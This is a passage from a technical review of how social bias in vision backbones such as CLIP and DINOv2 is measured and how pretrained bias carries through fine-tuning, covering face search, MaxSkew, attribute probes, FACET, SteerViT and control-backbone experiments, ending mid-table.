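**Searching for similar faces.** The remaining indicator works on the features directly. The tester takes a face from Casual Conversations, finds the K most similar faces among the roughly 24,000 in the UTK-Faces dataset, and calculates the share with the same gender, called precision at K. If seven of the ten faces nearest to a woman's picture are women, precision at 10 is 0.7. Random picks would score about 0.5, because UTK-Faces is roughly balanced by gender.

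The label-trained model's precision was 25 points lower for women than for men. The gap was 20 points for self-supervised training on ImageNet and 11 for the hashtag-trained model. With self-supervised training on Instagram, precision reached about 95 percent for lighter-skinned women and for men of either skin tone, but was about 10 points lower for darker-skinned women. Most of this improvement came as the training set grew from one million to 32 million pictures, with little further gain at a billion.

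A good score on this test means that the features reliably separate women from men in every group. That helps someone searching a photo collection, but it also makes gender easy for any later classifier to use as a shortcut.

### Skew in search results

With CLIP and similar models, the tester can search a collection of portraits using words that have nothing to do with gender or race, such as "a smart person". A common measure of the result is MaxSkew@k. For each group g, the tester calculates

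skew(g) = ln [ (share of g among the top k results) / (share of g that would be fair) ],

and MaxSkew@k is the largest of these values. Suppose the collection is half women, and the top ten results for "a smart person" show seven men and three women. The skew is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for men and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for women, so MaxSkew@10 is 0.34. A perfectly balanced result would score zero. With two groups and equal shares as the standard, the worst possible score is ln 2, or 0.69.

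The score depends on what the tester considers fair. If fair results are those that match the make-up of the collection, and 70 percent of its portraits show men, the same ten results score zero.

Chance inflates MaxSkew when k is small. Ten portraits picked at random from a large balanced collection have an average MaxSkew of 0.21, so a score of 0.34 for one query is weak evidence of bias. For 1,000 random portraits, the average is only about 0.025. MaxSkew can also fail to show that a group is missing from the results. If the missing group makes up a tenth of the collection and the others keep their relative proportions, MaxSkew is only ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. Reporting the smallest skew as well would reveal the missing group.

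### Predicting gender or race from the features

An attribute probe is a small classifier, usually a single linear layer, that predicts a sensitive attribute from frozen features. The tester trains it on some labelled faces, measures its accuracy on others, and compares that accuracy with chance.

In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict gender and race from DINOv2 features of 30,000 faces. The probes were 90 percent accurate for gender and 61 percent accurate for race, where guessing among the seven categories would get about 14 percent. DINOv2 was trained without captions or category labels, so features can carry this information even when it isn't labeled or described in training.

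A successful probe shows that a later classifier could use the attribute, but not that it will. It also doesn't show a stereotype, since features can separate women from men without placing either closer to images of kitchens. The probe may rely on hair or clothing more than on the face. If a linear probe fails, a more flexible classifier might still recover the attribute.

Goyal and colleagues avoid probes on principle, because training one means building a gender or race recogniser for a fairness test, which the terms of many fairness datasets increasingly prohibit. Their face search gives related information without training anything.

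### Recognising what people do

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that tests whether a model treats people of different groups equally when its task is to recognise something other than their group, which an attribute probe can't show. It has 32,000 images of about 50,000 people in 52 categories such as doctor, guitarist and backpacker. A tester runs a classifier, detector or segmentation model on the images and compares its errors between groups. The rules allow the images to be used only for testing, not training.

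The team first searched captions and tags for candidate images rather than using a vision model, whose own bias could have affected which people entered the benchmark. Trained annotators from several world regions then discarded about 80 percent of the candidates, drew a box around each relevant person, and recorded the person's category, apparent gender presentation, apparent age group and skin tone.

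FACET's categories overlap with those of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, so classifiers trained on ImageNet-21k can run on FACET unchanged. CLIP can choose among the category names directly. A self-supervised backbone again needs a classifier, so its score partly reflects how the tester trained that classifier.

Yasser and colleagues tested CLIP on 42 of the categories before switching off any attention heads. They found significant differences between women and men in 19 categories and between age groups in seven. The errors matched familiar stereotypes. CLIP recognised 83.1 percent of the female nurses but 44.9 percent of the male ones. It labelled 20.1 percent of the male nurses as doctors, compared with 3.1 percent of the female nurses. Among doctors, it recognised 37.2 percent of the men and 13.4 percent of the women.

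Gustafson and colleagues note that a person in scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, and they let annotators add a second category in such cases. If the female doctors in FACET wear scrubs more often than the male ones, clothing could account for part of the gap between them. Comparing women and men in similar clothes would test this.

### What developers report about their own backbones

Developers of large backbones have adopted parts of the Meta protocol. The *DINOv2* paper includes the household test and the harmful-label test, while Siméoni and colleagues' fairness section covers household income and region. Neither test measures associations such as that of women with family, so a good result doesn't rule out that kind of bias.

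According to the text of *DINOv2*, the model does 25.7 percent worse on African homes than on European ones, but the scores in its table, 74.0 for Africa and 89.7 for Europe, give a drop of 17.5 percent. Siméoni and colleagues also put the drop at just over 17 percent. They report a drop of over 14 percent for DINOv3, so the regional gap has narrowed slightly. A reader who relied on the 25.7 percent figure would see a much larger improvement.

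*DataComp* (2023), which compares ways of choosing training data for CLIP, reports tests on two sets of household objects and two sets of faces. On Dollar Street, its models had a smaller gap between the average and the worst-off income group than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 did, but the more accurate of its models had larger gaps. On GeoDE, an object set that is also geographically varied, the gap was smaller than on Dollar Street for both DataComp's models and the ImageNet ones, so reporting only GeoDE would make the same backbone look fairer.

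### When the bias appears above the frozen backbone

Some newer systems keep the backbone frozen and add layers that let a text prompt steer its features. SteerViT does this with DINOv2. Given the prompt "the red car", it produces a heatmap showing where the car is. In October 2026, Azizi and colleagues published a test of what it does when the prompt gives no visible reason to choose one person over another.

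Researchers arranged pictures of four people in a square, moved them through all four positions so that position could not affect the result, and recorded which person received the most heat in the model's heat map. With two women and two men in the square, the model selected a man for the prompt "the person" 84.6 percent of the time. In the captions that trained the added layers, words such as "person" referred to a man 63 percent of the time, so the model exaggerated a pattern in its training data. With four women of different races, the model selected the Black woman for the prompt "the man" 75.6 percent of the time, where an even choice would give 25 percent.

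In synthetic pictures, the model selected the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words such as "the thief" than for occupation words (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 17.2). It selected the Black person 12.8 points more often for "the monkey" than for "the dog".

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the result for "the man". When the model was shown one person at a time, it recognised the gender of 94 to 99 percent of people in every racial group correctly. The bias appeared only when it chose among several people, none of whom fit the prompt.

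Azizi and colleagues trace the bias to the added layers. With the text switched off, the heatmap favoured neither men nor the Black woman. Giving the real prompt to only the last two of the six added layers reproduced 93 percent of the crime effect. The words "criminal" and "thief" never occur in the captions used to train these layers, and the frozen text network does not place crime words closer to "Black" than occupation words.

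The backbone may still contribute to the crime effect. As Azizi and colleagues point out, the heatmap without text is the same for every prompt, so the difference between crime words and occupation words has to be zero. That control cannot rule out that DINOv2 already places Black people closer to whatever the added layers treat as criminal, and the probes show that its features encode race. All seven released versions of SteerViT, which use several backbones, showed the crime effect, with sizes from 2.4 to 9.2 points. Whether or not the backbone contributes, testing DINOv2's unsteered heatmap would not have revealed the effect.

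SteerViT also has no way to decline a prompt. Its heatmap values always add up to one, so some part of the picture receives heat even if the prompt is "the pizza" and there is no pizza. Azizi and colleagues tested whether a flatter heatmap signalled prompts that the model should refuse, such as "the criminal". The area under the ROC curve was 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

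They then retrained the added layers with an extra output for "no answer" and with training examples that rewarded an even spread over people. The separation score rose to 0.997. At the standard threshold, the new version rejected 99.8 percent of the sensitive words used in training and 62 percent of those it had not seen in training. The crime effect fell from 9.2 to 1.4 points on the synthetic pictures, but only from 2.6 to 1.8 on ordinary photographs.

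### Who assigns the groups

Most of these tests group people by how they look to someone else. Gustafson and colleagues therefore refer to perceived skin tone and perceived gender presentation. They asked three annotators to judge each person's skin tone, since lighting changes how skin looks and the annotators' own skin tone can affect their judgement. Each annotator chose at least two neighbouring shades on a ten-shade scale, so their benchmark records a range of shades for each person instead of a single one.

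Participants in Casual Conversations, unusually, stated their own gender, while UTK-Faces labels only apparent gender. The face search in the Meta protocol compares the two kinds of label, so some mismatches may come from the labels rather than the features.

This objection is more serious for some claims than for others. If the worry is that a system treats people according to their appearance, apparent gender is arguably the right thing to record. It is a poor basis for claims about how people who identify in a certain way will fare. Small groups also drop out of the analysis entirely, because only 55 of the 25,416 people in the test by Yasser and colleagues had the non-binary label, too few in any category to analyse.

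Labelling errors can distort the measured gap between two groups. Suppose the groups are equally large and annotators put a random 10 percent of each into the other. A true gap of 30 points would then appear as 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 30 = 24 points. If the annotators instead make most of their mistakes on dark photographs, where the model also struggles, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

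### Which pictures the tester chooses

Steed and Caliskan's results show how much the choice of pictures can affect measured bias. Their main test of how iGPT associates Black and White Americans with pleasant and unpleasant images used six pictures per group. It gave a score of −0.62, which was opposite to the usual human bias and not significant. A second test with 40 pictures per group gave 1.16 (p < 0.001). The association between men and science scored 0.44 with pictures taken largely from Google searches, but zero when the pictures showed equal numbers of Black and White people.

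The brightness of pictures can also produce a score, as the pixel-shuffling experiment by Sirotkin and colleagues showed. Some associations became more significant after shuffling, including one that compared pictures of Abraham Lincoln and Donald Trump. Running the same test on a network with random weights is an easy check, because any association it shows cannot come from training.

The SteerViT study uses matched synthetic portraits, which show the same person in the same scene with only race or gender changed, so background and pose cannot explain a difference. But these portraits may not show how large a bias is in practice. The crime effect was 9.2 points on the portraits, 4.7 on real faces arranged in the same way and 2.6 on ordinary photographs.

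In tests that use text, the wording of the prompt also affects the result. Compared with the equivalent prompt for "person", "a CEO" selected the Black person 12 points more often, while "CEO" without the article selected the Black person 31 points less often. Azizi and colleagues recalculated their confidence intervals by resampling the prompts as well as the pictures. Most of the main effects remained clearly above zero, but the 3.3-point excess in selection of Black people for ape and monkey words on real faces did not.

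## How pretrained bias survives retraining on labelled data

Retraining a backbone on carefully chosen images may not remove the bias it learned in pretraining. Some of the network's weights may make no difference to how well it fits the new images, and training then leaves them unchanged. Salman and colleagues gave this explanation in 2022, and they used control backbones to look for the effect.

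### Weights that retraining leaves alone

Suppose a linear model gives an image the score w · x, where x stands for the image's features and w for the weights, and let y be the correct score. If training minimises the squared error, each step on one image changes the weights by

−η × (w · x − y) × x,

where η is the step size. The part in brackets is a single number, the error on that image, so the step moves the weights along x and in no other direction. (The logistic loss that classifiers often use changes this number but not the direction.) After any number of steps, the total change is a sum of multiples of the new images' feature vectors. If a direction is at right angles to all of these vectors, the model's sensitivity along it stays exactly as pretraining left it. Such directions always exist when there are fewer images than features.

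Suppose a model tells dogs from cats using three features: snout length, ear height and whether a person is in the picture. A positive score means "dog" and a negative one "cat". During pretraining, dogs usually appeared with their owners, which left the model with weights of (0.5, 0.2, 1.5). The developer then retrains it on one dog, (2, 1, 0), with a correct score of 1, and one cat, (1, 2, 0), with a correct score of −1. Neither picture contains a person.

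The dog scores 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. With η at 0.1, the step subtracts 0.02 × (2, 1, 0), and the weights become (0.46, 0.18, 1.5). The cat then scores 0.82, which is 1.82 too high, and the next step takes the weights to (0.278, −0.184, 1.5). If training continues, the weights settle at (1, −1, 1.5), which gives both pictures the right score.

The third weight is still 1.5. The same cat with a person beside it, (1, 2, 1), scores 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the model classifies it as a dog. A control backbone that started at (0.5, 0.2, 0) would end at (1, −1, 0) and correctly score this cat −1. The difference of 1.5 between the two scores is bias transfer.

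The developer could fix the problem by adding one training picture, the cat with the person, because the only weights that fit all three pictures would be (1, −1, 0). Putting a person in both of the original pictures would not be enough. The weights would settle near (0.65, −1.35, 1.04), and a dog without a person would score −0.04, just low enough to count as a cat. The new images have to include some with people and some without, and the presence of a person must not correlate with the label.

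### Where the linear argument stops

Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even weights the data don't affect. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, such a weight loses 0.1 percent per step. After 1,000 steps, the 1.5 in the example would be down to 0.55, but a short retraining run would leave most of it in place.

Deep networks are a bigger complication because earlier layers compute the features that later layers use. A training step that improves the score for an image of a dog without a person can also change how the network responds to people. The linear argument requires some directions to stay unchanged during training, and a deep network doesn't guarantee this for any direction.

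The argument does not quite describe fixed-feature transfer either. Salman and colleagues start the new last layer from random weights, so it has no old weight on the biased feature to preserve. If a bias carries over, it must be because the frozen backbone still responds to the feature and the new layer learns to use that response.

*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) goes beyond the plain linear model by analysing linear models that build each coefficient from several trained parameters. To leading order, the solution depends on which coefficients pretraining made nonzero and on their signs, but not on their sizes. Keeping an inherited sign adds no penalty, while reversing it adds a penalty of twice the size of the new coefficient. Nothing at that order pushes an inherited but useless coefficient towards zero. The paper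 studies how to recover the right coefficients and does not address social bias, but it gives another reason why a bias could remain when the new data carry no information about it.

### Planting a bias in ImageNet

To see whether real networks behave like this, Salman and colleagues pasted a yellow square onto some of ImageNet's dog pictures, for example a tenth of them, without changing the labels. They trained one ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on the altered images and another on the clean ones as the control backbone. They then retrained both for other tasks whose training images had no yellow squares. For each model, they measured the share of correctly classified test images that it got wrong once they added the square.

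When the features were frozen, models built on the altered backbone made more of these errors than models built on the clean one across a range of new tasks. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it. Putting squares on more of the dog pictures made the original network more sensitive to the squares, but after retraining, sensitivity had no clear relation to the number of pictures with squares. A bias that comes from a few pretraining images may therefore carry over as strongly as one that comes from many.

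They also tried to cancel the bias by adding the square at random to images of every class in the new data. This worked when all layers could change, but not completely when only the last one could, probably because the frozen features mix the square with useful information about dogs. The last layer then cannot discard the square without losing some of that information.

In an appendix, Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with other standard architectures, retraining them on CIFAR-10. The square's effect still carried over when the features were frozen, but under full fine-tuning, every architecture except ResNet-18 seemed to resist it better. The main paper's experiments all use ResNet-18, so they may overstate how much bias survives full fine-tuning.

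### Dogs with owners, and older men

A yellow square is an artificial bias, so Salman and colleagues also tested patterns that occur in ordinary photographs. They assembled a pretraining set from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so that people appeared with dogs but never with cats. The control set had no people. They then retrained both models on 485 new pictures of each animal, also without people. The model pretrained on the biased set remained highly sensitive to people, whether retraining changed only the last layer or the whole network. The control model also responded slightly to people, though it had never seen any, perhaps because of other objects that tend to appear with them. Without a control, the bias transfer would therefore have looked larger than it was.

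In the CelebA experiment, the biased pretraining set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. The control set had 2,500 of each. The team then retrained both models to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 other faces, with each gender split evenly between old and young. Women made up all of the faces in one version, 80 percent in another and 50 percent in the third. In every version, the model pretrained on the biased set was more sensitive to gender than the control, under both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning.

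In both experiments, the developers retrained the backbone on a task it had already learned. A shortcut carries over more easily in that case than it would with a general-purpose backbone. The pretraining sets were also tiny by current standards.

The remaining experiment tested biases that an ordinary ImageNet backbone had learned without anyone planting or amplifying them. Such a network is more likely to predict "tennis ball" when an image contains a round yellow shape, and "chainlink fence" when it contains a chain-like pattern. CIFAR-10 has neither category. Salman and colleagues pasted the shapes onto CIFAR-10 test images and found that the predictions of models pretrained on ImageNet and retrained on CIFAR-10 shifted heavily towards particular categories. Models trained only on CIFAR-10 were not affected. The same happened with hats on CIFAR-10, and with one or both of the other shapes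 on datasets of birds, flowers, food, aircraft and scenes.

The control here is weaker than in the other experiments, because a network without pretraining differs from an ImageNet backbone in far more than its response to yellow circles. Isolating the shortcut would require pretraining a second backbone on ImageNet with the tennis balls removed. Pretraining can also lower a bias relative to training from scratch. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that networks learn from ImageNet to rely on where things are in a picture. Retrained models kept some of this reliance, but they relied on position slightly less than models trained from scratch.

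The table summarises these experiments. "Remains" means that the retrained model still showed more of the bias than its control.

| Bias in the backbone | New labelled images | Only the last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | No squares | Remains | Remains, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares at random in every class | Not fully removed | Removed |
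| People with dogs | No people | Remains | Remains |
| Older men, younger women | Equal numbers of all four groups | Remains | Remains |
| ImageNet shapes | No categories matching the shapes | Remains | Remains |

### A backbone trained to recognise gender

A year later, Wang and Russakovsky asked how often a bias in the backbone matters and what a developer can do about it. They retrained every layer of a ResNet-50 in all their experiments, so their results show the most that fine-tuning can do about such a bias.

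Wang and Russakovsky trained one backbone on CelebA to tell women from men. Nobody would deploy such a backbone for another task, but training it this way guarantees features with a strong gender signal. They trained three control backbones to recognise hats, bangs or chubby faces instead. They call these controls less biased rather than unbiased, because a network can also pick up some gender information from hats and bangs.

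They then retrained all four backbones on 1,024 images to recognise each of 11 other attributes, and measured the gap in false positive rates between women and men. For seven attributes, the gap was no larger with the gender-trained backbone than with the most biased control, but it was larger for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags.

Part of the difference lies in the correlation between the attribute and gender, which Wang and Russakovsky define as

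(women with the attribute) / (women with the attribute + men with the attribute).

In a set with equal numbers of women and men, a figure of 50 percent means there is no correlation. The further the figure is from 50, the more a model gains on the training data by using gender as a clue.

Salience, or how easily a network learns the attribute compared with gender, also matters. To measure it, the researchers trained a network on pictures in which the attribute and gender always went together, so it could use either one to classify them. They then tested it on all four combinations to see which it had learned. Eyeglasses are easy to spot, and the network learned them rather than gender. When the attribute was a slightly open mouth, it learned gender instead.

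They estimated both effects in a regression on 22 observations, two for each of the 11 attributes, one at its natural correlation and one at 80 percent. Both effects were statistically significant. A backbone's gender bias was more likely to matter when the attribute was strongly tied to gender and hard to see. However, the uncertainty is large. The estimate for correlation was 2.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 3.85.

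### When more data help

Wang and Russakovsky also varied the number of new images from 16 to about 130,000. With few images, the gender-trained backbone usually produced a larger gap than the control. The difference was negligible from around 512 images upwards for earrings, and from about 4,096 for eye bags, which are less salient and more strongly correlated with gender.

When images were scarce, a network with no pretraining had a smaller gap than either pretrained backbone. But its AUC, the probability that it scores a random picture with the attribute above a random picture without it, was lower than theirs until it was trained on the whole dataset. Training from scratch is therefore a poor way to avoid pretrained bias when images are scarce, which is when the bias is most likely to carry over.

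In their appendix, Wang and Russakovsky describe a case in which more data made things worse. They divided COCO into images with objects strongly associated with one gender and images without such objects. They then retrained a backbone that had learned to recognise gender and a control that had learned to recognise outdoor parks. On the strongly gendered half, the difference in bias between the two grew as the number of training images rose from 1,000 to 10,000. They suspect that these images were so skewed that using gender as a shortcut kept helping the model.

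A medical example fits this explanation, although the shortcut is not a social one. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found an attention head in an ImageNet-trained network that focused on corner text in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After they retrained all layers on X-rays, the head still did so in 121 of those 123. They argue that corner text helps predict the diagnosis in the new data too, because hospitals differ in how they label X-rays and how many sick patients they see. They did not test this by removing the link between text and diagnosis.

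Switching the head off changed the model's answers no more often for the affected X-rays than for the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. Another possible explanation is that the text hardly influences the diagnosis. Evidence that an internal behaviour survives retraining therefore does not show that it causes errors.

### Changing the mix of labelled images

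Collecting thousands of new images may be too expensive, so Wang and Russakovsky tried changing which images they used while keeping the number at 1,024. They used off-the-shelf backbones in this experiment, including the self-supervised MoCo.

In the eye-bag task, women made up 20 percent of the people with eye bags. MoCo reached an AUC of 0.88, but its false positive rate was 46 percentage points lower for women than for men (a gap of −0.46). When women's share in the training set was 30 percent, the gap shrank to −0.27 and the AUC stayed at 0.88. At 40 percent, the gap was only −0.05, and the AUC dropped slightly to 0.85. The test images kept the original 20 percent throughout, so the best training set did not match the data on which the model would run.

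The first change means replacing ten men with ten women in every 100 people with eye bags. If no more pictures of women are available, the developer can get the same effect on the correlation by counting each woman with eye bags about 1.7 times as heavily as each man with them. Reweighting worked less well but still helped. Going from 20 to 30 percent women this way narrowed the gap from −0.45 to −0.34, while the AUC went from 0.892 to 0.886. With only 128 images, reducing the gap took larger changes in the mix.

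Results on COCO were noisier but in the same direction. For recognising chairs, a backbone pretrained on scenes was more accurate than MoCo but had a larger gap (−0.024 against −0.015). Raising the share of women among the people pictured with chairs from 20 to 40 percent cut the scene backbone's gap to −0.002 with no loss of accuracy.

These results show that a developer can shrink the gap without replacing the backbone, but not how much of the original gap came from the backbone. Four out of five people with eye bags in the training data were men, which would teach even an unbiased network to associate eye bags with men. The better mix may have removed a bias that came from the labelled images, or offset one that came from pretraining.

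### Objects that the backbone has rarely seen

Wang and Russakovsky found much the same for underrepresentation. They defined a category with two subtypes, such as light hair made up of blond and brown, and pretrained one backbone on each subtype. They then retrained both on 128 images split equally between the subtypes. The backbone pretrained without a subtype scored 0.124 lower in AUC on it than the other backbone, averaged over 12 pairs of subtypes. With 1,024 images, the difference shrank to 0.036.

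In a harder version, the subtype missing from pretraining made up only 10 percent of the positive examples. For 6 of the 12 pairs with 128 images, and 8 of the 12 with 1,024, raising its share to 30 percent was enough to match the backbone pretrained with it.

Wang and Russakovsky ran a more realistic test with the Dollar Street household photographs. They trained models to recognise 15 objects using 128 images, 90 percent from COCO, whose pictures come mostly from richer regions, and 10 percent from Dollar Street. The right object was among the top five answers 8.4 percent of the time with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, and 13.1 percent with one pretrained on GeoDE, a geographically varied object set. Raising the share of Dollar Street images to 20 percent, which meant replacing about 13 pictures, brought the ImageNet backbone to 21.7 percent, a larger improvement than switching to the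 GeoDE backbone.

All three scores are low. The model presumably chose among more than 15 labels, since guessing among 15 would have put the right one in the top five a third of the time. Only the ImageNet backbone got the extra household pictures in this comparison, so GeoDE might have kept its lead with the same pictures. The scores are averages over the whole test set, so they do not show whether the gap between rich and poor homes narrowed.

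### Label-trained and self-supervised backbones

The type of pretraining might affect how much of a bias survives. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, compared six backbones before and after full fine-tuning on COCO or the much larger Open Images. They measured how similar a backbone's features are for, say, pictures of cars and pictures of cars with a man, and ranked many such pairs by similarity. Their bias transfer score is the correlation between the rankings before and after fine-tuning. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated.

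| Backbone | Pretraining | Score after COCO | Score after Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet labels | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BiT (ResNet-50) | Labels of the larger ImageNet-21k | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP (transformer) | Web captions | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR (ResNet-50) | Self-supervised, ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| MoCo (ResNet-50) | Self-supervised, ImageNet | 0.37 | 0.27 |

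Ranjit and colleagues conclude that supervised backbones trained on large datasets, a group they take to include CLIP, keep more of their bias than self-supervised ones. The table only weakly supports this. MoCo fits the claim, but SimCLR scores about as high as the supervised networks, and ResNet-18, which is supervised, has the lowest score on COCO. There are only two self-supervised networks, and they differ so much that the type of supervision may not be what matters. Most backbones score lower on Open Images, which is easier to explain, since more new data should change the features more.

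A high score can also reflect similarities that have little to do with gender, rather than a gap between groups. Before fine-tuning, BiT placed pictures of cars closer to pictures of cars with men than to pictures of cars with women. After fine-tuning on COCO, the two distances were about equal, so this particular bias had gone, but the overall score was still about 0.8.

Association tests on the same networks show that fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken a stereotype. After training on Open Images, BiT's association of men with surfboards and women with fashion rose from 0.74 to 1.04, while CLIP's fell from 1.03 to 0.58 and MoCo's fell from 0.44 to a value indistinguishable from zero. Ranjit and colleagues had no control backbone for any of these comparisons, so they could not tell whether a remaining association had survived from pretraining or been relearned from the new images.

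### Why the two main papers disagree

Salman and colleagues warn that pretrained biases tend to remain after retraining, even when the new data do not contain them. Wang and Russakovsky emphasise that fairly small changes to the new data can correct these biases. They suggest that the disagreement arises because Salman and colleagues froze layers of the network.

Freezing the backbone explains some of the disagreement. The effect of the yellow square survived retraining on balanced data only when the backbone was frozen. But the link between age and gender also survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 faces divided equally among the four groups. The backbones in the eye-bag experiment gave the same result as each other with fewer than half as many images, so sample size does not explain the rest of the disagreement.

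Freezing the backbone doesn't always preserve a bias either. Wang and Russakovsky mention work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining only the last layer was enough to overcome a spurious correlation, although the retraining used all of CelebA's roughly 130,000 training images. LoRA is a compromise between freezing the backbone and full fine-tuning. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that it adds to them. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) found no consistent difference in fairness between LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA looked less fair in a few cases with one vision transformer, but not with a more powerful one.

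The pretraining tasks may matter more. The backbone in the age experiment had learned to classify age by using gender, and retraining continued the same task. Wang and Russakovsky's backbone had learned to classify gender and then had to learn a new task, such as recognising earrings. A network that can nearly do its task at the start makes fewer errors on the new images, so retraining changes its weights less. Neither paper tests this explanation.

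The papers also use different standards for success. Salman and colleagues ask whether a model with a biased start still differs from its control, and they count any clear difference as bias transfer. Wang and Russakovsky ask whether a developer can reduce the total gap to an acceptable level with little loss of accuracy. Both can be right about the same model, because a well-chosen training set could offset whatever part of the backbone's bias remains. The model would then be fair on the images tested, but the gap might return if the data changed.

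### Newer backbones

The networks in these experiments are small and old, and it would be a mistake to assume that their behaviour carries over to DINOv3.

The most thorough recent test with control backbones is *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers froze nine public backbones, including CLIP, DINOv3 and several trained on medical images, and added a simple classifier for each of 13 findings on chest X-rays. They also trained 22 backbones of their own, starting from DINOv3, and included one with random weights.

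Within each hospital, they measured the difference in false positive rates between the race groups with the highest and lowest rates. The median difference was 9.2 points for the public backbones, 9.6 for those they had trained on race-balanced X-rays and 9.3 for the random one. Because the random backbone had learned nothing and still produced a similar gap, pretraining is unlikely to be the main source.

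This comparison has limits. A classifier built on a random backbone is poorer, so it raises more false alarms when it must still find most sick patients, and this leaves more room for a gap. The race-balanced backbones had also inherited whatever DINOv3 had already learned. Pretraining also made some difference. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared training tasks over all patients, learning from X-rays paired with their written reports gave a smaller gap than the alternatives in 51 of the 54 comparisons with a significant difference.

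How strongly the features encode race doesn't determine the performance gap between groups either. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, trained different sets of new layers on top of one frozen medical backbone. Of the four layer combinations they compared, the one that drew on the backbone's early layers encoded race most weakly, yet it had some of the largest performance gaps.

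Two other papers from 2026 do find that less gender information in the features leads to smaller gaps. *FairSplit* (2026) adds a small trained layer to frozen CLIP and DINOv2 backbones and keeps only the part of the layer's output that carries little gender information. New classifiers for a related CelebA attribute then had smaller gaps on every measure and kept at least 95 percent of their average precision. On DINOv2, the four gap measures fell by 61 to 93 percent. The gap therefore depends on gender information in the features, but the classifier could have learned to use that information from correlations in CelebA.

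*BiasFlow* (2026) comes closer to a control-backbone test. It trains networks to recognise blond hair, with and without a method that suppresses gender-related features, then freezes them and trains a new last layer to recognise smiles. In one setup, the suppression reduced the disparity between groups from 9.5 to 5.5 percent and raised accuracy from 80.4 to 82.4 percent. The paper describes its results as mixed and does not claim to have established the cause of the improvement.

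Full fine-tuning does not guarantee fairness in newer models. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025), full fine-tuning increased unfairness between age and gender groups in all but one model. None of these papers uses a current backbone to repeat Wang and Russakovsky's experiment, which varied the number and mix of labelled images, so its thresholds of 512 and 4,096 images may not apply to current backbones.

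### What the remedy requires

The corrections that worked in experiments by Salman and colleagues and by Wang and Russakovsky all relied on labelled images. A developer has to know which pictures show women and which show eye bags to raise the share of women among people with eye bags. Similarly, someone has to label what is in household photographs from poorer regions to add them to the training set.

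In unsupervised domain adaptation, a developer can still choose or reweight the labelled source images. But those images come from the old setting, where bar soap may be rare and a stove may look different. A developer with unlabelled photographs from Asian homes cannot increase the share that show bar soap, because nobody has recorded which ones do.

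## Whether a bias score for the features predicts bias in the finished system

A developer without labels from the target domain can still run the tests for frozen features and choose the backbone with the lowest bias score. That helps only if the score predicts bias in the finished system. Two papers from 2025 reach opposite conclusions about whether it does. The main difference between them is that one uses the features unchanged, while the other passes them through newly trained layers.

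### Searching with the features as they are

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth et al., 2025) tested zero-shot retrieval, in which a model ranks pictures or texts by cosine similarity without further training. The models were two sizes of CLIP, and BLIP-2, which can also compare images with text.

The faces came from the Chicago Face Database, which has 597 photographs of people who stated their own race and gender. For each of six groups (Asian, Black and White women and men), the team blended pairs of faces from that group and used 1,000 of the resulting pictures. They also used 900 everyday pictures that people had rated for pleasantness, about 20,000 words with similar ratings, and 864 phrases that name a group. They put each word or phrase into plain sentences such as "This is the word happy".

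In one experiment, the bias score for a picture of a Black woman compares its similarity to sentences with the 25 most positive words and to sentences with the 25 most negative. The model then retrieves the 500 sentences closest to the picture, and the team averages their ratings. The team does this for all 1,000 pictures of Black women and calculates the rank correlation between the bias scores and the average ratings. A high correlation means that the pictures with the most negative scores also retrieve the most negative words.

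The correlation averaged 0.83 over 114 such analyses. Some were checks that involve no bias, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words, but the experiments on bias gave similar averages.

| The model starts from | It retrieves | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Rated words | 0.81 |
| Phrases naming a group | Rated pictures | 0.78 |
| Rated pictures | Phrases naming a group | 0.91 |
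| Rated words | Faces | 0.78 |

Much of this agreement arises because both measures use the same similarities. If a picture lies close to the positive words in the test, positive words will also tend to rank high in its search results. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship is not automatic, since its strength varies. When BLIP-2 searches started from phrases naming a group, for example, the correlation was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men.

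The correlation also compares pictures within one group and one model. If every picture of a Black woman moved equally far towards negative words, their ranking would stay the same, and so would the correlation. A developer therefore can't use a high value to judge which of two backbones is fairer. A high value does support the narrower claim that a search engine using unmodified features will reproduce the associations in them.

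### The ranking of backbones changes with the pictures

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos and colleagues compared 29 CLIP models that differed in architecture, amount of training data and length of training. They used 4,614 pictures of people to measure how much each model's ability to find the right caption varied between groups.

They then sorted the pictures into six clusters in each model's feature space and looked for sets of at least 100 pictures that were clustered together in all 29 models. They found five such sets and named each after what its pictures had in common. The table shows how well the ranking of models by bias on each set matched their ranking on all the pictures.

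| Set of pictures | Gender bias | Skin-tone bias |
|---|---|---|
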